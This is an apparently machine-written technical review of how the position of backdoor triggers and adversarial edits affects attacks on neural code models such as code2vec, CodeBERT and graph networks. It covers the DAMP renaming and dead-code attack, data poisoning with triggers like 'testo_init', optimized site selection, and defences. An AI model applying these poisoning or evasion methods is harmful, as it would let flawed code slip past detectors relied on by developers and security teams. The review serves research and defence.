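# How the position of triggers and adversarial changes affects attacks on neural source-code models

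## Code models, inserted code and what position means

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns a label, a name, a summary, a search score or more code. Programmers and security teams use these models to flag functions that may contain a flaw, find duplicated code, search large repositories and suggest names. Edits that change a program's text but not its behaviour are called semantics-preserving edits. Even small edits of this kind can mislead a code model, and sometimes renaming a variable or adding a statement that does nothing is enough.

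*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 68 papers, sorts the attacks by when the attacker acts. In an adversarial attack, the attacker searches for an edit to the input that makes a finished model err. In a backdoor attack, the attacker slips examples containing a chosen pattern, the trigger, into the training data, and the finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Both attacks rely on renamed variables and dead code (code that never runs or whose result nothing uses), so a reader cannot tell from an odd variable name which attack it belongs to. The edit's position in the program may still matter more in one attack than in the other.

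### A function with its sites numbered

The Java method below counts the numbers in a list that exceed a limit. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the experiments. The comments mark points where someone could insert a statement, and are not part of the program.

```java
int countAbove(int[] values, int limit) {
    // I1
    int total = 0;
    // I2
    for (int v : values) {
        // I3
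        if (v > limit) {
            // I4
            total = total + 1;
        }
    }
    // I5
    return total;
}
```

A site is any place where an edit can go. I1 to I5 are insertion sites. I5 is the last legal one because a Java compiler rejects a statement after the return. The identifiers (the names in the program) are the rename sites.

| Site | Identifier | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
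| R1 | `countAbove` | 1 |
| R2 | `values` | 2 |
| R3 | `limit` | 2 |
| R4 | `total` | 4 |
| R5 | `v` | 2 |

Here is a renaming at R4, using `testo_init`, a string that serves as a backdoor trigger in several of the experiments:

```java
int countAbove(int[] values, int limit) {
    int testo_init = 0;
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v > limit) {
            testo_init = testo_init + 1;
        }
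    }
    return testo_init;
}
```

And here is a dead-code insertion at I5. The declaration is one that Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, added to a sorting method:

```java
int countAbove(int[] values, int limit) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v > limit) {
            total = total + 1;
        }
    }
    int upperhexdigits;
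    return total;
}
```

All three versions return the same number for the same input, provided the new name does not collide with one already in use. Yefet and colleagues used only these two kinds of edit because they are safe without any analysis of the program. Swapping two statements can also be safe, but proving it requires analyzing the program.

### How the function reaches the model

Most models in this literature take code as a sequence of tokens. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) lists the usual steps. A tokenizer normalises the text, splits it into units (typically fragments of words), replaces each unit with an integer from a fixed vocabulary, then pads short inputs and cuts long ones. An unusual name such as `upperhexdigits` may become several tokens.

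Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) introduced CodeBERT, a model of this type with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The input starts with a special marker, whose final vector represents the whole function when the model classifies or ranks it. Attention, the operation by which each token's vector draws on the others, does not itself account for token order, so CodeBERT also uses a learned vector for each position in the sequence, a feature inherited from its parent design. An insertion at I1 therefore moves every later token to a new position, whereas an insertion at I5 moves only the return statement and the closing brace.

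CodeT5 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *CodeT5*, 2021) handles token order differently. Like the T5 text model it builds on, it adjusts attention according to the distance between two tokens. Inserted code therefore increases the distance between tokens on opposite sides of it and leaves other distances unchanged. The model has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers. Names are important to it by design, because part of its training, as *CodeT5-RNN* (2026) describes, consists of recognising which tokens are identifiers and recovering them when they are masked.

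Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) pre-trained UniXcoder on syntax trees, the nested structures a parser builds from code. They flattened each tree into a sequence by writing every internal node twice, once where its contents begin and once where they end, which keeps all the structure. But flattening makes the input 70% longer, so when they adapted the model to particular tasks, they fed it only the leaves of the tree, which are the source tokens. When adapted this way, UniXcoder takes plain code as input, as CodeBERT does.

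The model code2vec takes in no sequence at all. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, parse a method into its syntax tree and extract paths from one leaf to another. For the statement `x = 7;` one path starts at `x`, climbs to the assignment node and descends to `7`. Each path, together with the two leaves at its ends, becomes a vector $\tilde{c}_i$, and the model represents the whole method as a weighted sum:

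$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde{c}_i$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive, add up to one and come from comparing each vector with a learned attention vector. The order of the vectors doesn't affect their weighted sum. Alon and colleagues chose this design because they hypothesized that whether a path exists matters more than where it appears in the method.

These definitions imply that moving `int upperhexdigits;` from I1 to I2 or I5 changes very little for code2vec, because all three sites lie in the same block and the new leaves connect to the rest of the method through the same kinds of nodes. Moving it to I4 does change the paths, since they then run through the if statement and the loop. In a long method, even a move within one block can alter which paths are included, because code2vec discards paths that are too long or span too many sibling statements, and in training it sampled at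 most 200 paths per method.

Names also provide much of the information code2vec uses. With the full input, it scored 58.4 on F1, a measure that balances missed and spurious words in the predicted name. The score fell to 40.6 when only the paths were hidden and to 12.3 when only the leaf values were hidden. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) describes a related model, code2seq, which encodes each path node by node and generates the name piece by piece.

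Graph models, such as the gated graph neural network (GGNN), represent program elements as nodes and the relations between them as edges. For example, an edge might link a variable to the place where the program last wrote to it. The effect of an inserted statement depends on which nodes it connects to, not directly on its line number. An unused declaration connects to few nodes because nothing reads it.

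### The length limit

Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating fix reversal* that vulnerability detectors built on CodeBERT and similar models use only the first 510 tokens of a function. In PrimeVul, the training set they examined, 79% of the fixes in vulnerable functions longer than 4,000 tokens lie entirely past that point. The model can then receive identical input for the vulnerable and repaired versions, a problem that *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) also reports. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research on language models, gives the example of CVE-2014-2669, where the line that causes an integer overflow falls outside a 512-token window. The review found truncation problems in 28% of the papers it covered.

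The token limit can cut off either the original code or the inserted trigger. If a function has 505 tokens and the limit is 510, a 12-token statement inserted at the top fits completely, but the last 7 tokens of the original code are lost. If the statement is inserted at the very end, only its first 5 tokens fit. An attack that fails at the end of a long function may therefore have failed because the trigger was truncated, rather than because of how the model treats that part of a program. Renaming can also push code past the limit, though on a smaller scale. If `total` is one token and the new name is four, renaming the four occurrences at R4 adds 12 tokens.

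The token limit varies by task. Feng and colleagues cut inputs at 200 tokens for code search, and Guo and colleagues cut code at 256 for search and at 512 for one of their clone detection datasets. Newer models accept far longer inputs, but experimenters do not always use the full length: *Evaluating LLaMA 3.2 for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) set a limit of 1,024 tokens on a model that accepts 128,000, to save computation. Accuracy can also fall even when the whole input fits. *Trace Gadgets* (2025) found that appending irrelevant functions made models less accurate at understanding the target function, particularly smaller models. Another workaround, in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), is to trim long functions to the lines a security patch changed, plus some context. This keeps the flaw in the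 input but requires the patch in advance, which is not available when scanning new code.

Code length alone can also distort a model's prediction. Bian and colleagues inserted comments containing no words into a vulnerable function, which raised CodeBERT's estimate of the probability that it was vulnerable above the alarm threshold. They attribute this to the training data, where 0.27% of the shortest functions were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest. An inserted statement may therefore shift a prediction just by making the function longer.

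### The tasks and what an attacker wants from them

Four tasks recur in the experiments.

- **Defect detection:** the model labels a function as defective or not. An attacker usually wants defective code to pass as clean.
- **Clone detection:** the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and the attacker wants real clones to go unnoticed.
- **Code search:** the model ranks snippets against a query in ordinary language. Here the attacker wants a particular snippet, perhaps a buggy one, near the top.
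- **Method naming:** the model predicts a method's name from its body, and any wrong name may count as success. R1 is not available as a site in this task, since the name there is the answer.

### The two attacks, defined

Write $f_\theta$ for a model with weights $\theta$, and $c$ for a function to which the model gives the correct output $y$. Let $\Delta(c)$ be the set of edits the attacker may make. Yefet and colleagues define an adversarial attack as a search for an edit $\delta$ in that set such that

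$$f_\theta(\delta(c)) = y_{bad}$$

where $y_{bad}$ is a wrong output of the attacker's choosing. This is the targeted version. In the non-targeted version any output other than $y$ will do. The weights stay constant throughout, and only the input changes. The resulting edit is an adversarial perturbation, and the search fits it to one program and one model.

In a backdoor attack the weights are what the attacker changes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, start from clean data $X$, a trigger $t^*$ and a target output $y^*$. The attacker adds a set of poisoned examples $X^*$, each of them a snippet $s$ with the trigger worked in, written $s \oplus t^*$, and labelled $y^*$. Training then minimises

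$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim X}\,L(f_\theta(s),\,y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(s\oplus t^*,\,y^*)\sim X^*}\,L(f_\theta(s\oplus t^*),\,y^*)$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary code, so that nobody notices anything wrong. The second ties the trigger to the target. Sun and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data, a share known as the poisoning rate. Once training is over the attacker has no searching left to do and simply adds the trigger to any function that should get the target output.

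Position is implicit in both definitions. For the adversarial attack, it is part of $\Delta(c)$, since choosing an edit includes choosing its site (some attacks search over sites as well). For the backdoor, it is part of $\oplus$, which denotes inserting the trigger without specifying where.

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the attack gets the output it aims for. Papers differ on which inputs count. For defect and clone detection, Sun and colleagues take the test examples whose true label is not the target, add the trigger, and compute

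$$ASR = \frac{N_{flipped}}{N_{non\text{-}target}} \times 100\%$$

where $N_{flipped}$ is the number the model now assigns to the target label. Read literally, the formula gives the attack credit for defective functions that the model would have passed with no trigger in them. That could matter, as the clean CodeBERT detector in the same study is right only 62.41% of the time. A comparison between sites is safer if it also reports the result with no edit. Adversarial studies tend to avoid the problem by starting from programs the model gets right.

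Code search has no label to flip, so researchers use the average normalized rank (ANR). For a set of queries $Q$ and a result list $S$,

$$ANR = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{Rank(Q_i, s')}{|S|}$$

where $s'$ is the snippet with the trigger. Results appear as percentages, and lower means a stronger attack. Sun and colleagues attack snippets that start out halfway down the list. An ANR of 9.11 means that a snippet has climbed from there to about tenth place among 100 candidates, close enough to the top for a developer to pick it.

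### Three meanings of position

Papers use the word "position" for different things, and results that look contradictory sometimes concern different ones.

For an inserted statement, position means the gap between two lines, such as I1 or I4. The inserted text occupies one place and shifts everything after it.

With renaming, position means which identifier gets the new name. Sun and colleagues use the word this way, numbering the function name and the variables and calling each one a position. A position in this sense can cover several lines, because renaming an identifier changes every occurrence. Renaming `total` alters the declaration, the assignment inside the loop and the return statement, so R4 has no single line. Identifiers also differ in how heavily the model relies on them, which researchers estimate by masking one name at a time and measuring how the loss changes.

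For backdoors, position can also mean where the trigger appears in the poisoned training data. The CodePoisoner attack, for example, replaces the function name with `testo_init`, so every poisoned example has the trigger at R1. Whether the trigger also works at R4, where it never appeared in training, depends on whether the model learned to respond to the string alone or to the string at R1. This sense of position doesn't apply to adversarial perturbations, because no one trained the model on them.

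### What a test must hold fixed

Position sensitivity is how much an attack's success changes when the same edit is moved to another place in the code. Measuring it requires care in defining what counts as the same edit.

A test of whether an attack still works after being moved has to use the same string at both positions. If an attacker finds a name that works at R2, then runs a new search at R3 and finds a different name that works there, both sites are open to attack, but each name could easily fail at the other site. The model also has to stay the same, down to its weights, since a perturbation found against one network may do nothing to another.

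The number of occurrences also affects comparisons between positions. In the running example, a string changes four places at R4 but only one at R1, so if it succeeds at R4 and fails at R1, the extra copies could explain the whole difference. Comparing R2, R3 and R5 is fairer because each has two occurrences. Insertions are easier to compare because the same declaration adds one copy and the same number of tokens at I1 as at I5, as long as the function is short enough for both to fit within the limit.

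Testing the placement used in training takes more work, because that placement can't be changed once the model is trained. To compare R1 with R4 as training placements, a researcher must train at least two models and should keep the data, the trigger and the poisoning rate the same for both. Even then, a small gap in ASR between the two models may come from chance differences between training runs rather than from placement.

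## Unused variables at the end of a method: the DAMP attack

Yefet and colleagues describe their attack, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), as the first adversarial attack on models of high-level source code. One version adds a single unused variable at the end of a method. They report that other placements worked about as well, so DAMP is an early case in which position seemed not to matter. DAMP's two edits, renaming and dead-code insertion, are still the most common in tests of code models, according to the literature review *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025).

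DAMP is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker can compute gradients through the model. In principle, the attacker could use a similar model instead, but Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their edits transfer between models, even ones trained on the same data.

### From a gradient to a new name

DAMP uses the gradient of the loss to choose a new variable name. This is difficult because names are discrete. code2vec keeps a vocabulary of names with a learned vector for each, and normally looks a name up by its row number. A slightly larger row number does not mean a slightly different name, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the row number is zero almost everywhere.

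DAMP gets around this by writing the name as a one-hot vector $\bar{v}$, which has one entry for every name in the vocabulary, all of them zero except for a 1 at the current name. Multiplying $\bar{v}$ by the table of learned vectors picks out the same row as before, and the multiplication has a usable derivative. For a targeted attack, with $y_{bad}$ the wrong output the attacker wants, the step is

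$$v' = \bar{v} - \eta \cdot \nabla_{\bar{v}}\, L(f_\theta(c),\, y_{bad})$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Subtracting the gradient raises the entries of names that should bring the model closer to $y_{bad}$. The result is a blend of many names, which no program can contain, so DAMP takes the name with the largest entry.

The untargeted version uses the correct output $y$ and reverses the sign:

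$$v' = \bar{v} + \eta \cdot \nabla_{\bar{v}}\, L(f_\theta(c),\, y)$$

This moves the model away from the right answer without steering it towards any particular wrong one.

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but replacing one name with another is a large change, so the top-ranked name often fails. DAMP therefore runs a breadth-first search. Its width is the number of top-ranked names it keeps at each step, and its depth is the number of times it substitutes a name and recomputes the gradient. Against code2vec both were 2, so the search tried at most six new names, two at the first step and two more from each of those. By comparison, renaming one variable in the paper's sorting example can produce more than $10^{11}$ different programs. For the renaming attack, Yefet and colleagues picked the variable at random. They note that an attacker could try every variable and keep the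 best, and later attacks optimize the choice of site.

### The unused declaration

In the dead-code version, the attacker declares a new variable with a random name and then renames it, leaving the existing code unchanged. Deleting unused variables before the code is given to the model would stop this edit, but Yefet and colleagues point out that no program can detect unreachable code in every case.

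"Adversarial Examples for Models of Code" places the unused variable declaration at the end of the method and reports that other placements gave similar results in preliminary tests. It includes no table for those tests, so the number of placements and the size of any differences are unknown. A gap of five or ten points between the top and the bottom of a method could easily have been described as "similar."

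The remark also concerns attacks that run a new search for a name at each position. DAMP optimizes the name for the place where the variable is declared, so similar success rates at I1 and I5 in the running example would not show that the name found for I5 also works at I1.

A few of the paper's examples reuse a finished string. When Yefet and colleagues put `int introsorter = 0;` at the top of several methods, including one that reverses an array and one that finds the index of an element, code2vec predicted the name `sort` for each with a probability of 100%. The model also predicted `escape` both when `upperhexdigits` was an unused variable in a sorting method and when it was the loop variable in a method that checks whether a collection contains an item. But the first example changes only the program, and the second changes both the program and the position, so neither moves a string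 within one method. These examples are also exceptions, since Yefet and colleagues found that adversarial edits generally did not transfer from one program to another.

A more recent attack, in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026), uses a language model to write one to four harmless lines for each block of the program, which produces candidates at many sites instead of one.

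### How often it worked

The code2vec experiments used Java methods that the model had named correctly and that had at least one variable or argument to rename. An untargeted attack succeeded if the predicted name changed at all. A targeted attack succeeded only if the model predicted the attacker's chosen name. The experiments used ten such targets, drawn at random from names that were common in the training data. The paper reports robustness, which is 100 minus the success rate, but the table gives success rates in percent.

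| Attack on code2vec | Renaming | Unused declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, random name with no search | 65.9 | 45.1 |
| Untargeted, DAMP | 94.0 | 78.2 |
| Targeted, DAMP, median of ten targets | 34.1 | 12.4 |
| Targeted, DAMP, `mergeFrom` | 89.6 | 77.4 |
| Targeted, DAMP, `value` | 23.3 | 1.7 |

A random name in an unused declaration changed 45% of correct predictions, so the search accounts for only 33 of the 78 percentage points. Targeted attacks were much harder, and their success varied widely by target. `mergeFrom` was by far the easiest target for both edits, while an unused declaration succeeded about 2% of the time for `value` and `clear`. If placement does matter to code2vec, the effect would probably be clearer in these harder cases than in the untargeted attack, where so many names work that a new search can make up for a poor position.

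Renaming a variable worked better than adding an unused declaration on all ten targets. Yefet and colleagues suggest that this is because a renamed variable usually appears in several places, while an unused one appears only once. The two edits therefore differ in the number of changed tokens as well as in location, so the gap between their results is weak evidence about the effect of position.

The graph models were tested on a different task, VarMisuse, using C# code. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) introduced this task, in which the model is given a program with one variable use left blank and must choose which of the available variables belongs there. A successful attack makes the model choose the wrong variable, in effect recommending a bug. Against GGNN, renaming succeeded in 42.0% of untargeted attacks and 31.0% of targeted ones.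 Against GNN-FiLM, a later graph network, the rates were 16.5% and 12.4%. A brute-force search with the same number of trials succeeded less than 5% of the time on both models.

The measured success rates for an unused declaration come from code2vec alone, because the results table for the graph models has no dead-code column. We also can't conclude from the figures that graphs are inherently safer than paths, because the models also differ in task and size. The paper points out that code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, while the graph models choose among two to five variables, and that code2vec has about 350 million trainable parameters, compared with 1.6 million for GGNN.

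The two graph models are easier to compare because both did the same task. GNN-FiLM was more robust than GGNN, even though the attack took ten gradient steps against it and only three against GGNN. In GNN-FiLM (Brockschmidt, 2019), the message passed along an edge depends on both the sending and receiving nodes, whereas in GGNN it depends only on the sending node. Yefet and colleagues suspect that this difference limits the damage one misleading name can do.

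### Why line order might count for little

The design of code2vec offers an explanation for the placement remark, though Yefet and colleagues did not test it. In the weighted sum $v$ that represents a method, each path's weight is its own score divided by the total of all the scores. Let $Z$ be that total for the original paths. An unused declaration adds new paths, with scores summing to $Z'$ and a weighted average of $u$. If the original paths all survive, the method's new vector is

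$$v_{new} = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda\,u, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z'}{Z+Z'}$$

The attacker needs a name that makes $\lambda$ large and points $u$ towards the wrong answer. Line numbers appear nowhere in the formula.

Statement order can still affect code2vec through the direction of its paths. The model learns one vector for each complete path, so a path from `total` to `upperhexdigits` has a different vector from the same path in reverse. Moving the declaration from below a statement to above it can reverse every path between them.

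*On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* suggests that this effect is large. Swapping two independent statements within a block changed 65.4% of code2vec's predictions, more than any of the other five edits tested. The figure was lower for code2seq, at 43.3%, which the paper says is likely because that model reads each path in both directions. Adding an unused string declaration to a randomly chosen block changed 33.8% of code2vec's predictions.

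Part of the gap between 65.4% and 33.8% comes from the choice of methods. Only a small minority contained two statements that could be swapped. Code2vec had already misnamed many of these, and wrong predictions change more readily than correct ones. But a gap remains among the methods it had named correctly. In the largest dataset, swapping statements made about 37% of those predictions wrong, while adding an unused declaration made about 13% wrong. Code2vec is therefore quite sensitive to statement order. Moving an unused declaration may still have little effect, because it reverses only the declaration's own paths and leaves those between the real statements unchanged. The experiment cannot settle this, since it tried one random block per method and did not compare blocks.

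The argument is similar for a graph network. At each step, a GGNN node sums the messages from its neighbours, and the sum doesn't depend on their order. The edges of the syntax tree don't encode order either. Allamanis and colleagues therefore added edges from each token to the next, which give their model the order of the text, but the model relies more on other edges. It chose the right variable 55.3% of the time with only the tree and next-token edges, 78.4% with all edges except those two types, and 85.5% with the full graph.

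Distance in the graph should matter more to such a model. Information travels one edge per step, and the GGNN that DAMP attacked had six layers of message passing, so an edit more than six edges from the blank could not affect it. Six edges can span a lot of text. In one example, Yefet and colleagues renamed a local variable in a constructor, and the model then chose the wrong variable, `_setterBuilder`, in a separate method further down the file. The renamed variable took its value from a call on `_setterBuilder`, which puts the two close together in the graph. Swapping statements altered 29.0% of GGNN's predictions in the method-naming experiments, the lowest of the six edits.

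None of this extends to models that write code from left to right. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) reports a success rate of 62.1% for adversarial text placed 10 to 50 tokens before the point where the model starts writing, and 22.7% for text at least 300 tokens away. The paper attributes the drop to attention, which was 2.3 times as strong for the nearer tokens.

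### Defences, and whether they depend on where the name stands

Yefet and colleagues tested their defences on code2vec. The F1 column shows how well each model names methods without an attack. The undefended model scores 100 because the test set contains only methods that it names correctly. The other columns give the success rates of untargeted attacks, in percent. For the undefended model, the dead-code rate is one point lower here than in the paper's main results.

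| Defence | F1 | Renaming | Unused declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.0 | 77.2 |
| Hide all variable names at test time | 80.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide them in training as well | 90.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide one outlying name | 97.9 | 25.7 | 3.3 |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 31.2 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 86.4 | 68.9 |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 92.7 | 93.4 | 68.9 |

Replacing every variable name with the same "unknown" symbol works equally well at every site, because the attacker has no name left to optimize. The zeros in the table follow directly from this design, so they are not evidence that an extra declaration is harmless. The declaration still adds paths to the syntax tree. Hiding the names lowers F1 by 20 points, or by about 10 if they are also hidden during training, so that the model learns to rely on other clues.

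The outlier defence hides at most one name, the one that fits worst with the rest of the method:

$$z^* = \underset{z \in Var(c)}{\arg\max}\; \lVert m_z - e_z \rVert_2, \qquad m_z = \frac{1}{|Sym(c)|} \sum_{s \in Sym(c) \setminus \{z\}} e_s$$

Here $Var(c)$ is the set of variables in the method, $Sym(c)$ is the set of all its identifiers and literals, $e_s$ is the learned vector of the symbol $s$, and $m_z$ is in effect the average vector of the symbols other than $z$. The defence finds the variable furthest from that average and hides it if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold was set at 2.7, which lowered F1 by about 2 points. Both sets ignore order, so `upperhexdigits` has the same distance at I1 as at I5. Later detectors that remove one token at a time may score a variable differently at different positions, because they depend on how the model responds to each removal.

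The outlier defence stopped far more unused declarations than renamings, probably because hiding an inserted name leaves the original code intact, whereas hiding a renamed variable does not restore its old name. The defence did not reduce the attack's success when the target was `load`, where the unused declaration succeeded 14.7% of the time with the defence and 13.4% without it. Yefet and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had no access to the defence. An attacker who knew the defence's formula could restrict the search to names close to the method's average.

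Adversarial training, which includes attacked programs among the training examples, lowered F1 by 5 points and stopped nearly all the unused-declaration attacks. Fine-tuning a trained model on such programs did much worse on every measure. Unlike the outlier formula, neither method is independent of position by design, because what the model learns depends on the attacks in its training data. If every unused declaration in training was at the end of a method, the model could learn to discount names only there and remain vulnerable to the same declaration at the top.

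## Choosing which sites in a program to change

DAMP searches for a damaging name but not for a site to put it in. A follow-up, *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020), added more kinds of edit but still chose the site at random. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* (2021), Srikant, Liu and colleagues optimized the site as well as the new tokens. They compared optimized sites with random ones, picking the new tokens by the same method in both cases, which gives a direct estimate of how much an attacker gains from choosing the site freely.

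*Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) proposed using gradients to score how important each position is to a prediction, then sampling positions to change in proportion to their scores. Srikant and colleagues later chose the site and the token together by solving a single optimization problem.

### Two choices in one formula

Site selection means deciding which sites to change when the attacker may change at most $k$ of them. Site perturbation means deciding which token to put at each chosen site. Srikant and colleagues write the program $\mathcal{P}$ as a series of $n$ tokens, each a one-hot vector over a vocabulary $\Omega$. The altered program is

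$$\mathcal{P}' = (\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathcal{P} + \mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}$$

subject to

$$\mathbf{1}^T\mathbf{z}\le k,\quad \mathbf{z}\in\{0,1\}^n,\quad \mathbf{1}^T\mathbf{u}_i=1,\quad \mathbf{u}_i\in\{0,1\}^{|\Omega|}\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has one entry per token, equal to 1 where the attacker makes a change and 0 elsewhere. Each $\mathbf{u}_i$ is a one-hot vector that picks the new token for position $i$. The attacker looks for the $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ that minimize an attack loss, which falls as the model's output moves away from the correct answer.

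The paper illustrates this with a small Python function:

```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

The function has five sites that the attacker can change. The attacker can rename `b`, rename `r`, or insert a print statement before the first line, between the two lines or after the second. The function has 12 places if we count each print slot as a token and leave out punctuation and the function's name, which the model has to predict. For example, the attacker could rename `b` to `world` and print `set` at the end.

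| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `def` | slot | `b` | `=` | `0` | slot | `r` | `=` | `b` | `+` | `5` | slot |
| $z_i$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New token | | | `world` | | | | | | `world` | | | `set` |

At place 3 the formula gives $(1-1)\cdot\texttt{b} + 1\cdot\texttt{world}$, which is `world`. At place 7 it gives $(1-0)\cdot\texttt{r} + 0\cdot\mathbf{u}_7$, which is `r` whatever $\mathbf{u}_7$ contains. The result is

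```python
def foo():
    world = 0
    r = world + 5
    print("set")
```

and in the paper's illustration the predicted name changes from `foo` to `delete`.

The entries of $\mathbf{z}$ add up to 3 here, although the attacker changed only two sites. Read literally, the constraint would require $k=3$, and renaming `total` in the Java method `countAbove` would count as four changes because the name occurs four times. However, Srikant and colleagues describe $k$ as the number of sites, so a variable with four occurrences counts as one site, just as a print statement does. An optimizer that is free to choose sites may then favour names that occur often. Any advantage of chosen sites over random ones could come partly from changing these extra occurrences.

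The constraints as written also don't require $\mathbf{u}_3$ and $\mathbf{u}_9$ to select the same token. The attack has to ensure that separately, since renaming only one occurrence of `b` would break the program.

### Searching for the site and the token

Trying every combination is impractical even for this tiny function. There are ten ways to choose two of its five sites, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^8$ ways to fill each pair, for a total of a billion programs.

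Srikant and colleagues make the problem easier by letting the entries of $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ take any value between 0 and 1. If $z_3$ is 0.4, site 3 holds a blend of 60% `b` and 40% the new token. The model can process this blend because, as in DAMP, the tokens are one-hot vectors. The loss then has a slope with respect to both the choice of site and the choice of token.

They follow that slope with projected gradient descent. Each iteration takes a step of size $\alpha$ downhill and then moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints:

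$$\mathbf{z} \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(\mathbf{z}-\alpha\nabla_{\mathbf{z}}\,\ell_{attack}\big), \qquad \mathbf{u} \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(\mathbf{u}-\alpha\nabla_{\mathbf{u}}\,\ell_{attack}\big)$$

No constraint involves both $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{u}$, so the projection splits into one small problem for $\mathbf{z}$ and one for each $\mathbf{u}_i$. For $\mathbf{z}$, the solver clips every entry to between 0 and 1. If the total still exceeds $k$, it instead subtracts the same amount from every entry before clipping, so that the total is exactly $k$. With $k=1$ and entries of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, that amount is 0.35, and the entries become 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The solver does much the same for each $\mathbf{u}_i$, except that the total must always be 1. The paper's appendix prints the two solutions with $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ swapped. When the search ends, the attack treats the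 entries of $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ as probabilities and samples a program from them.

Srikant and colleagues tried two search methods. Joint optimization updates the sites $\mathbf{z}$ and the tokens $\mathbf{u}$ together. Alternating optimization improves the sites with the tokens fixed, then improves the tokens with the sites fixed. Each alternating iteration takes about twice as much computation, but the method needed three iterations where joint optimization needed about ten. They suggest that joint optimization tends to get stuck in poor solutions that the alternating search escapes.

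They also found that the loss was jagged, so the slope at one point was a poor guide to what lay a short distance away. Randomized smoothing replaces the loss with its average over nearby points:

$$\ell_{smooth}(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{u}) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\xi},\boldsymbol{\tau}}\big[\ell_{attack}(\mathbf{z}+\mu\boldsymbol{\xi},\ \mathbf{u}+\mu\boldsymbol{\tau})\big]$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ and $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ are random directions, and $\mu$, set to 0.01, keeps the displacement small. In practice the attack averages ten samples. Smoothing the token choice $\mathbf{u}$ helped most, so Srikant and colleagues smoothed only $\mathbf{u}$, not $\mathbf{z}$, to save time.

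### How much the choice of site added

Srikant and colleagues trained a SEQ2SEQ model to name methods in Python and Java code. The model reads a function's tokens in order and then writes the function's name piece by piece. They attacked only functions whose full name it predicted correctly, 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java. This selection favours functions the model handled well, as the Python model's F1 on the whole test set was only about 34.

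The attacker could use six kinds of edit:

- renaming local variables, parameters or object fields
- replacing `True` or `False` with an equivalent comparison
- inserting a print statement
- adding dead code behind a condition

Attack success rate here means the share of correctly predicted output tokens that the attack makes wrong. If the model correctly names a function `get_item_count` and the attack changes only the last word, the success rate is one in three. Yefet and colleagues would count this as a full success, so these percentages are not comparable with DAMP's.

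The Python results, in percent, were as follows.

| Attack | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Random site, random token | 0 | 0 |
| Random site, optimized token | 19.87 | 37.50 |
| Joint optimization | 23.32 | 41.95 |
| Alternating optimization | 23.16 | 43.53 |
| Joint optimization with smoothing | 23.95 | 48.70 |
| Alternating optimization with smoothing | 30.25 | 51.68 |

The second row is the attack from *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, which picks sites at random. Alternating optimization selects tokens with the same algorithm but also optimizes the choice of sites, so the gap between the two attacks, 3.29 points with one site and 6.03 with five, is the best available estimate of the value of site choice. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gap, since the random-site attack did not improve when run for more iterations.

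The paper's headline figure is a 52% relative improvement over the earlier attack, from a success rate of 19.87% to 30.25%. Choosing the site raised the success rate by about 17% in relative terms, and most of the gain came when smoothing was added to the token search. The two effects can't be fully separated, because better tokens can also lead the alternating search to different sites. Testing smoothing at random sites would have helped to separate them, but the results include no such test.

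The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. Srikant and colleagues conclude that random edits have little effect and that attacks must choose their edits in a principled way. But in the DAMP experiments, random names often changed code2vec's correct predictions. Although the models and the scoring differ, it is surprising that thousands of random edits in two languages did not change a single output token. The random-site attack with optimized tokens is therefore a safer baseline.

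Further tests in the paper's appendix show how stable the gain from site choice is. The table below gives the percentage points that alternating optimization added to the random-site attack, and those that smoothing added to alternating optimization.

| Setting | Sites | Choosing the site | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 3.29 | 7.09 |
| Python | 5 | 6.03 | 8.15 |
| Java | 1 | 3.02 | 3.13 |
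| Java | 5 | 0.25 | 7.12 |
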